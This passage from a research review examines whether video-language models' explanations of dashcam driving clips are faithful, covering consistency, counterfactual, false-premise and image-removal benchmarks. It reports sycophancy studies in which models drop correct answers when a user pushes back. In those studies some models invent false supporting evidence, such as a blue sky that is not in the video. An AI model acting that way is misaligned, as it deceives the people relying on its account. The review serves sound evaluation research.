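The questions about the four clips were causal, contrastive and counterfactual, so they mainly test the first two conditions. Testing the third would require pairs of questions such as "Was the light amber?" and "Was the driver too cautious?" A good answer to the second question would make clear that it is a matter of judgement.

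The researchers stress the fourth condition in particular. Video-LLaMA2 could have declined to answer in the scene where it gave a false explanation. Declining is often the right response to dashcam video, because the clip may not contain the reason for the manoeuvre. But a model that declined every question would fully meet the fourth condition and be useless, so the condition has to be applied together with the others. A test of it has to count unnecessary refusals as well as false explanations. Larger studies have measured how well models judge when to abstain.

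### How much a correct follow-up is worth

Some follow-up questions are much easier to answer without the video than others. Suppose a model has written that the car stopped for a red light, and someone asks what the car would have done at green. Anyone who knows the rules of the road could say that it would have driven on, so a correct answer is hardly evidence that the model found the light in the frames. Now suppose a pedestrian was also on the crossing in front of the car. The car would still have waited, and a model that relied on the usual link between green lights and moving cars would get this wrong.

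Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers. After a correct answer to a follow-up, the odds that the first explanation is visually grounded are

odds after = odds before × P(correct | grounded) / P(correct | not grounded)

The number of follow-up questions a model passes matters less than how hard they would have been to pass by guessing. If a model with a grounded explanation answers the easy question correctly 95% of the time, and a model without one does so 90% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability of grounding from 50% to only about 51%. If the figures for the question about the pedestrian are 80% and 30%, a correct answer raises it from 50% to about 73%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for Video-LLaMA2.

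Counterfactual questions about recorded video are also a problem because nobody can replay the scene with a different traffic light, so a person has to decide what the car would have done. This is easy for a red light. It is harder if the question is whether the driver would have overtaken the van had the road been dry, because the "correct" answer is then a person's reasonable guess about what the driver would have done.

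Asking a model about a change to a scene is also different from changing the scene. In their study of safety, Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an earlier method that removes a pedestrian from an image and runs the driving model again. The model's output changes from "Stop" to "Go", which is evidence that the pedestrian was affecting it. Asking Video-LLaMA2 what would happen without the pedestrian leaves the frames unchanged, and the answer depends on what the model has learned about traffic.

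We learn more when a model fails a follow-up question than when it passes an easy one. If two of its answers contradict each other, at least one is false. A passenger can work this out without seeing the road, but she can't tell which answer is false. For example, a model may correctly state that a car braked for a dog, then wrongly add that it didn't swerve because a lorry was alongside. A failed follow-up is therefore a reason to check the first explanation, which may still be right.

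### When the first answer influences the next

If the model's first answer stays in the conversation, it can also distort the answers to follow-up questions, because the model reads it along with each new question. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests how strongly an earlier false statement affects later answers. Its example is a visually impaired person who asks whether to cross a street. The model gives the right advice when it gets only this question, but if it has first described the street incorrectly, it tells the person to cross.

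The main test used 4,973 questions about everyday images. Each model answered every question twice, once with no prior conversation and once after a conversation that contained a false description of the image. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly without the false description and 15% after it. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the description, it gave the planted false answer to about 78% after it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4V fell much less, from 60% to 52%. The image was available throughout, so the models could have used it to correct the description.

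In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended this to six-turn conversations and found that the problem persisted in newer models. Accuracy fell sharply after a misleading premise in the third turn and stayed low until the fifth. The answers in such conversations can agree with each other while becoming less faithful to the image. Accuracy recovered considerably after an instruction in the last turn to look closely at the image again. This suggests that the models still had access to the visual evidence but had been giving more weight to the text.

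These experiments used still images and deliberately planted errors, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real conversation about driving. Even so, they give a reason to doubt that agreement between answers in one conversation shows they are correct. If a car runs a red light and Video-LLaVA writes that the light turned green, the model may then say that the car would have stopped at red, partly because this is consistent with its earlier, false answer.

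Researchers could ask each follow-up question in a new conversation, where the model has no access to its earlier answer. If it again reports a green light, it isn't copying that answer. But the first explanation then has no effect on the later answers, because the model has to work each of them out from the frames. Agreement means that the model repeatedly reaches the same conclusion, which may be because it reads the clip correctly or because it makes the same assumption each time.

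### Whether consistent answers show faithfulness

Atakishiyev and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the model also answers difficult follow-up questions correctly. This idea has some merit. If a model stopped because it detected a red light, it should be able to answer questions about the light's colour and what a different colour would have meant. A made-up reason should be harder to maintain over several questions.

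The Alberta criterion is also stricter than a test of consistency because it requires the answers to be correct. A model that calls a green light red, and then says the car would have gone at green, is consistent but fails the criterion. However, the criterion only works if the person asking the questions already knows what happened. The researchers could watch the clips, but a passenger looking at her phone, or an investigator with only a written log, can only check whether the answers are consistent, so a consistent false story would pass.

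The criterion fails even when every answer is correct. Suppose a clip contains a red light, and the model writes "the car stopped for a red light" because that is the most common reason for stopping at a junction. When someone then asks what colour the light is, the model uses the frames and answers correctly. It can also correctly say what would have happened at green. All its statements are true, but the light in the clip played no part in producing the first one. The follow-up questions tested what the model could find out when asked, which may differ from what it used to write the explanation.

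The criterion is also difficult to reconcile with the same study's warning that a model's justification of its own answer is not guaranteed to be faithful. In a discussion of medical diagnosis, the study contrasts such justifications with rationale extraction, in which one network selects words from a radiology report and a second network makes the diagnosis from those words alone. Nothing else in the report can influence the second network. Follow-up questions do not restrict Video-LLaMA2 in this way. They only request more explanation, and it is unclear why a fourth request would secure faithfulness if the first could not.

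Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make the objection in a general form in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They reviewed tests of text-only models that change the input or the written reasoning, then check whether the answer and explanation respond as they should if the explanation is faithful. In their view, these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model trained to imitate both answers and explanations could produce them through different internal processes, even when they agree. They argue that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be for the explanation to count as faithful.

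The tests gave widely different results on the same 11 models and five tasks. GPT-2, the oldest and weakest model, is an extreme case. One test replaces the model's reasoning with dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Another rewords the reasoning and counts it as faithful if the answer stays the same. On a reasoning task, GPT-2 scored 0% on the first test and 100% on the second because neither edit changed its answers. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore look completely unfaithful or completely faithful, depending on the test.

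There is some evidence that vision-language models may produce answers and explanations by separate routes. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) hid different parts of the input to four models with 7 billion parameters each and measured how this changed the probability of each output word. The image contributed significantly more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers. An explanation may therefore describe details of the picture that had little influence on the answer it is supposed to justify. The result does not prove this, because explanations usually mention more of the picture than short answers do, and a faithful explanation might also need more of the image.

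Checking whether the usual tests can recognise a faithful explanation requires explanations whose faithfulness is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created some by editing facts in text models. For instance, they could edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Both copies would answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first. They tried seven tests on versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and all seven often did no better than chance.

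In another study, more consistent answers came with less faithful explanations, though this was partly due to the measure used. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six text models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. They then removed the facts that a model had cited, one by one, to see whether its answer changed, which happened for only 23.3% of the facts. The more consistently a model had answered a question, the fewer of its cited facts seemed to matter (rank correlation −0.47).

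But a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten is less likely to change it after any edit, so some of this correlation is built into the measure. A cited fact may also have influenced the answer even if other facts were enough without it. A car facing both a red light and a stationary queue would still stop if someone removed the light from the picture, but that wouldn't show that the light had no influence. The medical result is a reason not to use consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness, but it does not establish that consistent models are less faithful.

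Despite the dispute, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) still uses a measure based on self-consistency. The researchers edit a model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then give it to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. A switch shows that the text of an explanation can influence the model, but the original explanation may not have influenced the model's first answer.

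Video-LLaMA2's correct answers to the follow-up questions are evidence that it could answer several related questions about three clips. They make it less likely that its explanations were stock phrases unrelated to the scene, especially where the answer was hard to guess. However, they don't show how it arrived at the first explanation.

### What four scenes can settle

Three successes out of four sounds like 75%, but the sample is so small that this figure means very little. Suppose the four clips were a random sample, and let p be the share of all such clips in which Video-LLaMA2 would answer everything correctly. An exact 95% binomial interval runs from the value of p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the value at which three or fewer would:

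lower limit: 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

upper limit: 1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The result is compatible with a model that fails on four clips out of five and with one that almost never fails. Even with four successes out of four, the lower limit for the success rate would have been about 40%. With 30 successes out of 40, the interval would narrow to roughly 59% to 87%. Counting each follow-up question as a separate trial would not solve the problem, because a model that misreads a clip will probably get several questions about it wrong.

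LLaVA failed all five false-premise questions, but this result is also compatible with a model that would handle up to about 52% of such questions correctly. Comparing its answers to the two questions about each image is more informative than the failure rate, because LLaVA did better on the ordinary question every time.

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals because the researchers did not draw their scenes at random. They say they chose them carefully, and BDD-A itself concentrates on busy and critical traffic. Difficult traffic would make the models look worse than they are on an ordinary journey, while clips with an obvious cause, such as a clearly visible red light, would make them look better. A slightly different false premise might also have been easier for the models to reject. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment with LLaVA was small, and they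 call for more varied scenes and more participants.

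## Consistency tests with reworded questions and paired scenes

The Alberta researchers could judge every follow-up answer by hand because they had only four clips. Larger studies make a controlled change to the question or the scene and score the model's response by a fixed rule. Some changes, such as rewording the question or reordering the options, should not affect a model's answer that a car stopped for a red light. Other changes, such as negating the question, should alter the answer. If a model answers "yes" to both "Was the light red?" and "Was the light not red?", one answer must be wrong.

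Consistency tests can reveal a mistake even when researchers don't know why the driver braked. However, each kind of test is easy to pass on its own. A model that always answers "yes" gives the same answer however the question is worded, and a model that answers at random often changes its answer when the scene changes. Researchers therefore need to vary both the question and the scene, and to check that the answers are correct, since a model can be consistently wrong.

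### Shuffled answer options

*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced FutureVQA, a set of about 2,700 multiple-choice questions about driving clips. Five people wrote the questions and correct answers for individual clips, GPT-4o added plausible wrong options, and people then checked that only one of the four options was correct.

The smallest change they made was to shuffle the options. They define a model's flip rate on a question as the probability that its preferred answer changes:

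flip rate = P(top answer after a random shuffle ≠ top answer before it)

Answers are compared by content, so "yellow" counts as the same answer whether it is option A or option C. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a flip rate of zero. Under the stricter rule used for the main results, the model answers each question in four rounds, with the options shuffled each time, and scores only if it is right in all four.

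The table shows results for questions about a frame that the model could see. The last two columns are calculations from the one-round score, explained below. All figures are percentages.

| | Right in one round | Right in all four | Expected if rounds were independent | Expected if answers were known or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 79.1 | 69.1 | 39.1 | 72.2 |
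| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 66.1 | 33.7 | 68.4 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 20.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4 | 58.1 | 18.3 | 54.0 |
| CogVLM, 17 billion parameters | 53.1 | 29.3 | 8.0 | 37.7 |

If a model had the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and its errors in different rounds were independent, it would answer a question correctly in all four rounds with probability p⁴. For Video-LLaMA2, that is 0.676⁴, or 20.9%. Its actual score of 54.3% is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated on particular questions.

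Now suppose instead that the model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Its expected scores are

one round: s + (1 − s)/4

four rounds: s + (1 − s)/4⁴

Video-LLaMA2's one-round score implies that s is 56.8%, which predicts a four-round score of 57.0%. This is close to the actual score, and the predictions for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are about as close. These results fit the view of Chang and colleagues that guessing causes most of the drop. On this estimate, about 11 points of Video-LLaMA2's one-round score came from lucky guesses.

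The calculation fits the other two models less well. LLaVA-Video kept more of its score than predicted, probably because it repeats the same wrong answer to some questions instead of guessing. CogVLM lost more than predicted, which suggests that the order of the options affected its answers even to questions it could often get right. Shuffling the options can't distinguish guessing from a tendency to choose option A, because A is the correct answer in about a quarter of the rounds. Repeating a question with the options in the same order would help to distinguish them.

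Some of the errors were in the format of the answer and had nothing to do with driving. The original Qwen-VL's score fell from 24.6% to 4.6%, but the model often gave replies such as "The answer is A", which the scoring rejected.

### Questions about the next twelve seconds

In FutureVQA's main task, a model receives five seconds of video at one frame per second, then answers a question about an unseen frame 1 to 12 seconds later. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in all four rounds.

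| | Frame shown | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 69.1 | 61.9 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 41.2 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 58.1 | 53.7 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| The researchers' base model | 63.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 38.1 |
| The same model after training | 64.0 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |

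GPT-4o did better than LLaVA-Video when it could see the frame, but much worse when asked about the scene 12 seconds ahead. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at reading a scene without being good at predicting how it will develop. Some decline is unavoidable, since nobody can know which car will be on the far right of the picture in 12 seconds. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to weaknesses in the models.

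A model can also score far above chance at 12 seconds without forecasting anything. Pure guessing would succeed in all four rounds only 0.4% of the time, but some questions ask about objects that are not in the scene, and most models continued to do well on these as the horizon grew. For example, "None" is a sensible answer to a question about blue cars on most streets, and a model can choose it in every round even when the options are shuffled.

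Chang and colleagues also describe how a model may read the present scene correctly but then give an answer about the future that contradicts it. In an invented example, a model might recognise that a van is signalling and moving left, then place the van in the right-hand lane two seconds later. A model may also predict the right events but in an impossible order. Chang and colleagues illustrate both problems but don't report how often they occur.

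Their remedy was self-supervised training, in which a model instead of human annotators supplied the training material. The base model, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a 34-billion-parameter language model, first described real future frames. A copy then learned to produce those descriptions from the preceding frames alone, with less weight on the more distant future. When answering, the trained model also described the intermediate moments step by step.

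Training raised the model's accuracy by 5.5 points at 12 seconds but by only 0.6 points at 1 second. Without the step-by-step descriptions, the model scored 41.3% instead of 43.6% at 12 seconds, so they account for part of the gain. The gap between one round and four rounds on visible frames narrowed only slightly, from 10.0 to 8.3 points. The training therefore helped mainly with forecasting. It is unclear whether it reduced contradictions, because the researchers did not count them.

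### Rewording and negation

A passenger is more likely to reword a question than to shuffle a list of options. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested the effect of rewording on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 still images. Because the test used no video, its results don't show how the models handle motion.

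The questions are ones a driver might ask, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The researchers wrote rules that derive each answer from existing labels, such as those for weather, time of day, traffic light states and the positions of road users. This makes the answer key reproducible, but a rule can be too crude for questions that call for judgement. The researchers also produced two paraphrases and a negated version of each question.

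The table shows their results on the weather task, in per cent. "Weather pairs changed" is the share of cases in which a model changed its answer after the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no | Paraphrase consistency | Accuracy on negated questions | Weather pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
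| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 80.0 | 36.6 | 13.4 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 80.9 | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 73.4 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 52.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 32.6 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM reaches it with a strong bias towards answering "no". It is therefore much more likely than PaliGemma to miss, for example, that a driver should slow down for ice.

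The six models were fairly stable under paraphrase, with agreement rates of 78.5% to 87.1%. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because a model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would agree with its earlier answer half the time, and one that always answered "yes" would agree every time. A negation test is harder to pass in these ways. A model that ignored the word "not" would give the same answer to both versions of a question and get one of them wrong, so its accuracy on negated questions would be about 100% minus its accuracy on the originals.

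On that basis, Moondream would score about 40% if it ignored every "not", and it scored 36.6%. LLaVA-OneVision would score about 22% and InternVL3 about 24%, but they scored 44.2% and 52.2%. They probably took account of the negation in some questions and missed it in others, though scores this close to 50% could also come from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL handled negated questions almost as well as the originals. Its size can't explain this, since two of the other models are slightly larger.

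Gangisetty and colleagues repeated the test on 200 front-camera images of junctions from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Accuracy on negated questions was again poor, at 40.6% to 56.8%. They treat the results as the same pattern as on the weather task, but paraphrase consistency was much lower, at 55.3% to 61.1%. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 86.8% on weather to 55.3% on junctions, the lowest of the six models. Stability under rewording evidently depends on the subject of the question, so a model that answers consistently about weather may not do so about who is turning where.

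The accuracy figures for these junction images are also less informative because the correct answer was "no" about three-quarters of the time, judging from the models' separate scores for "yes" and "no" questions. Always answering "no" would therefore score about 75%, more than every model except Qwen2.5-VL (78.8%). Qwen2.5-VL was right on 88.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 51.3% of those whose answer was "yes".

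On a separate set of 140 junction images from the dashcam dataset BDD100K, Qwen2.5-VL answered 87.0% of perception questions correctly but only 56.6% of questions about hazards. InternVL3 scored 86.7% and 80.9%. Both models could usually identify what was at the junction, but Qwen2.5-VL was much worse at judging whether it was dangerous. This result matters more for explanations because most explanations of braking depend on that judgment.

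### Changing the weather

Gangisetty and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depend on the scene by making foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime images. They used physics-based software for the fog and rain, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, for the snow. On average, the models changed their answers in 29.2% of the pairs. Answers changed more often with rain (33.0%) and fog (32.5%) than with snow (26.4%).

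Gangisetty and colleagues regard this as too little sensitivity. That is plausible for Moondream, which changed only 13.4% of its answers and was right on only 36.6% of questions about clear scenes. It seems to recommend bad-weather precautions whatever the weather. For the other models, the share of changed answers is hard to interpret because many answers should be the same in both scenes. Fog may be a reason to turn on the headlights, but it does not change the color of a traffic light or whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. A model that changed its answer in every pair would get the highest possible score, even though many of those changes would be wrong.

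PaliGemma changed the most answers, but it was less accurate overall than the three larger models. Some of its changes may have been mistakes. A more informative test would report two figures:

sensitivity = P(answer changes | correct answer changes)

stability = P(answer stays the same | correct answer stays the same)

Even these tests would need careful image editing. An image generator that adds snow can also blur a sign or alter a distant car, so a change in the model's answer may not be due to the snow.

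The researchers also replaced the images with blank ones. The models still often gave confident driving recommendations but sometimes declined to answer. In the main test, the researchers asked for "yes" or "no" and did not score unclear replies, so the models had little opportunity to answer that nothing was visible. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, also found that models gave plausible driving answers without images.

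For some of the failures, Gangisetty and colleagues asked models to give a short explanation based on visible evidence. Correct explanations referred to things in the picture, while incorrect ones tended to cite general safety advice or invented details, such as a wet road in a dry scene. A model asked for visual evidence may therefore not provide any. These cases came from a set of known failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such inventions are.

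### The same street without the crash

A stronger test changes the event itself. *CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with 305 real videos of traffic accidents. Annotators marked the opening of each video, the frames that decide what happens, and the part to be replaced. A driving world model, a program that generates realistic traffic video, then continued the opening with no accident. The researchers turned accidents into ordinary driving, rather than the reverse, because world models generate ordinary driving much more convincingly than crashes.

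GPT-5 wrote 1,776 pairs of questions about the videos, and people checked them. In each pair, one question describes what happened in the accident and the other describes something plausible that did not happen. If a van hits a motorcycle, for example, the pair might be "Does the van hit the motorcycle?" and "Does the van hit the parked car?" The correct answers are "yes" and "no" for the real video, and "no" to both for the generated one. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos.

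Under this rule, always answering "no" would get three of every four answers right but never complete a set, and tossing a coin would complete 6.25% of sets. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 model versions from eight families. Five of these versions appear below. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, so always answering "no" gives 50%. The third and fourth columns concern the question about the real event. All figures are percentages.

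| | Balanced accuracy | All four answers right | Answer changed between videos | Changed correctly, from yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.4 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion parameters | 64.9 | 11.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 60.3 | 10.7 | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3, 2 billion parameters | 55.4 | 6.5 | 40.9 | 21.7 |

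GPT-5 mini had the best score but completed only about a quarter of the sets. InternVL3.5 did best among the open models. Four of the ten open model versions scored below the 6.25% expected from coin flips.

Counting how often a model changes its answer is not enough, because the changes can be in the wrong direction. VideoLLaMA3 changed its answer in 40.9% of cases, more often than any other model, but about half of these changes were from "no" for the video with the accident to "yes" for the one without it. If Zhou and colleagues had used the same measure as the weather test, VideoLLaMA3 would have looked like the most visually grounded model.

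Qwen3-VL had a different problem, which was a tendency to answer "no". This was the main reason it rejected the false alternative for both videos in 91.1% of cases, and it often missed the accident as well. GPT-5 mini more often identified the accident and then also reported it in the video where it did not occur. A system that explained braking this way would sometimes report a collision only because the street looked as if one was about to happen.

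Models consistently had difficulty with questions about causes and what would have happened otherwise, and questions about which road users were involved tended to be easiest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models associate certain accident scenes with stereotypical causes. This would fit the mistakes in the Alberta case studies, where models gave reasons that would have been likely on another street.

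The generated videos could have made the test unfair if they contained obvious signs of being artificial, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on features from an existing video network to tell them from real videos. It was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A large video-language model might still detect signs that this classifier missed, and all the generated videos came from one world model. The comparison between companies' models and open ones also needs some caution because, to save money, Zhou and colleagues submitted the questions to the companies' models in batches for each video. If a model received both questions of a pair together, it may have been easier for it to detect that they could not both be true.

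Zhou and colleagues also used the paired videos to improve the answers. At each step, they computed the model's scores for possible next words twice, once with the video in question and once with its counterpart, then combined them:

new score = (1 + α) × score with this video − α × score with the counterpart

The method boosted words that fitted only the video in question and gave no boost to words that were equally likely with both videos. The factor α sets the strength of the effect. This raised Qwen3-VL's share of complete sets from 10.7% to 18.6% without any training, which suggests the model extracted more information about the event than its ordinary answers reflected. But an explainer in a car has no second recording in which the accident did not happen, so using the method on the road would require generating one.

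### False premises about road events

The Alberta researchers tested false premises on five images. *RoadSocial* (Parikh, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a much larger set of road videos from social media. The dataset has 13,200 videos from around the world, filmed by dashcams, phones, drones and fixed cameras, and the researchers reserved 1,200 for testing. Some questions have a false premise, and others ask about a road event in a video that does not show one.

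GPT-3.5 scored the answers of 18 video-language models from 0 to 100. On questions with false premises, GPT-4o scored 90.0 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 37.0. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 37.5, so making the model ten times larger did not help. Questions about unrelated videos were harder for most models. GPT-4o fell to 67.6, and the large LLaVA-OneVision scored 19.9. Dolphin, the only model built for driving, scored 71.8 on false premises but 21.3 on unrelated videos.

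These results make LLaVA's failure on all five Alberta images look less representative of later models, although several large newer models still accepted many false premises. Parikh and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on their training videos, which raised its score from 45.4 to 95.4 on false premises and from 21.1 to 87.6 on unrelated videos. Its scores on questions about real events also rose, so the gains did not come simply from learning to deny whatever a question assumes.

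A false premise can also come as a statement. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a task that gives a model a false statement about a driving scene, such as that a police officer is directing traffic near some cones. The model fails if it agrees. As in RoadSocial, the model receives the misleading information before it has given its own answer.

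### When the user insists

A passenger may also reject a correct explanation. Her disagreement alone should not change the model's answer, because the video frames are the same. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user.

Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, measured this in nine versions of video-language models. In most of their tests, a model answered a multiple-choice question about a video, and the user then expressed doubt or disagreed. They counted how many correct answers became wrong. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL changed 45.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 17.3% for its 72-billion version and 6.8% for GPT-4o mini.

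The researchers selected 367 videos on which Qwen2.5-VL had been easy to mislead, so these rates, particularly that model's, are likely to be higher than they would be on ordinary videos. The differences between kinds of question may be more useful. Across models and kinds of pressure, the rate of wrong reversals was highest for questions about what would happen next, at 22.5%, compared with 9.6% for questions about where something took place. Questions about causes were also more vulnerable than questions about places. A model may therefore be more easily pressured into abandoning a correct explanation of why a car braked than a correct statement that the car was at a junction.

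The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,013 questions about videos and followed each correct answer with a user message that denied it or asserted a false alternative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave up 54.8% of its correct answers, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave up 71.9%. The 7-billion-parameter LongVU gave up 28.7%, although it had answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

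The models also invented evidence for their new answers. Qwen3-VL correctly said that an athlete was indoors, but after the user denied this, it apologised and described a clear blue sky behind the athletes. In another case, it attributed its earlier, correct answer to poor lighting and motion blur. This is worse than changing the answer alone, because a passenger who mistakenly challenges a correct explanation could receive a detailed false one that seems to prove her right.

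The wording of the challenge affects how often models abandon correct answers. In a separate comparison, "Are you sure?" overturned 17.4% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers, while a harsh message that also stated that the answer was wrong overturned 40.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 7.6% and 9.2%. Tang and colleagues present these as results with the models' ordinary instructions, but the figures for the harsh message also appear among their results with a protective instruction. It is therefore safer to compare these figures with each other than with the 54.8% and 71.9% above.

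The protective instruction told the models to rely on the video and ignore misleading feedback. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of wrong reversals from 54.8% to 8.7%, but Qwen3-VL's only from 71.9% to 64.0%. A car company could add such an instruction easily, but would have to test it on the model it used.

It would also have to test whether the model still accepted valid corrections, because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on sycophancy but never fix a mistake. If the model reports a green light and the passenger points out that it was red, the model should check the frames and change its answer. Zhou, Hendy and colleagues defined a score for this, the share of wrong answers that a model fixes after a correction, but used it only to select videos.

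Neither study used a driving dataset, and both mostly tested a single challenge after the first answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026) notes that research on sustained pressure over several turns had until then covered only text. Conversation tests with planted falsehoods, such as *MM-Snowball*, run over several turns but use everyday images. RoadSocial uses road scenes but does not test pushback. It is therefore still unknown how often a model would abandon a correct explanation of a car's braking because a passenger kept disagreeing.

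## Tests that degrade or remove the images

A model's explanation is well founded only if the model used the frames to produce it. Researchers can test this by degrading or removing the images. If the explanation depends on the images, then without them the model should either explain the scene differently or write that it can't see the road. If it describes a pedestrian when every image is black, that description came from its language prior or from clues in the question.

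Scores from such tests are easy to misread. If a model answers 59% of questions correctly both with and without images, the images may still have affected its answers. It could have interpreted some scenes correctly and others incorrectly, then scored equally well by guessing when the images were removed. Only comparing the individual answers would settle this. A lower score without images is also ambiguous, because a model that rightly declines to answer when the picture is black gets no credit.

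### DriveBench

Xie, Kong and colleagues introduced DriveBench in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, which they released in January 2025 and published that year at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. DriveBench has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, but these come from only 200 moments of driving, taken from DriveLM, a dataset of questions about nuScenes scenes. Each moment has pictures from six cameras, and each picture has one clean and 15 damaged versions, which gives 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 frames. Of the questions, 1,261 are about the clean pictures and 19,237 are about the damaged ones.

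The 15 kinds of damage include fog, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, failed cameras and compression errors. In another setting, called text-only, all the images are black.

They tested 12 models on four tasks: perception (what is in the scene and how it is moving), prediction (which objects will matter next and how they will behave), planning (what the ego vehicle could safely do) and behaviour (how the ego vehicle is steering and how fast it is going). They instructed the models to explain their answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer and its explanation from 0 to 100.

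The table shows six models' average grades, first with clean images and then with black ones.

| | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 → 36.5 | 51.3 → 49.1 | 75.8 → 73.2 | 45.4 → 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 23.4 → 22.4 | 37.0 → 24.0 | 34.3 → 38.9 | 33.0 → 32.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 24.2 → 13.9 | 35.1 → 28.4 | 45.3 → 27.6 | 48.2 → 11.9 |
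| InternVL2, 8 billion | 32.4 → 33.6 | 45.5 → 48.9 | 53.3 → 34.6 | 54.6 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 30.1 → 17.7 | 49.4 → 5.6 | 61.3 → 53.4 | 51.3 → 39.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent, 7 billion | 16.9 → 8.8 | 44.3 → 4.7 | 68.7 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 27.8 |

GPT-4o's grades hardly changed without images. Results for the other models were more mixed, although Xie and colleagues describe little change as a pattern across tasks and models. Qwen2-VL's and DriveLM-Agent's grades fell almost to zero on prediction, though that task has only 61 questions. LLaVA-NeXT's grade fell by about three-quarters on behaviour. Planning came closest to the pattern, with four of the six models keeping at least 87% of their grade.

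The multiple-choice questions on perception can be scored without grading explanations. They have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with images and 59.5% without. Removing the images raised the score of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, from 56.5% to 58.5%, but lowered Qwen2-VL's from 60.0% to 23.5% and the older Phi-3's from 54.5% to 17.5%.

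Scores that far below chance on 200 questions can't come from random guessing. The models may have declined to answer, as they should have, or given replies that the scoring could not use. They may also have repeatedly chosen an option that was rarely correct. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 both scored exactly 23.5% without images, which would make sense if both had defaulted to the same option. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so a large drop is evidence that the images affected the output, but not that the model detected that the images were missing.

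### An invented pedestrian

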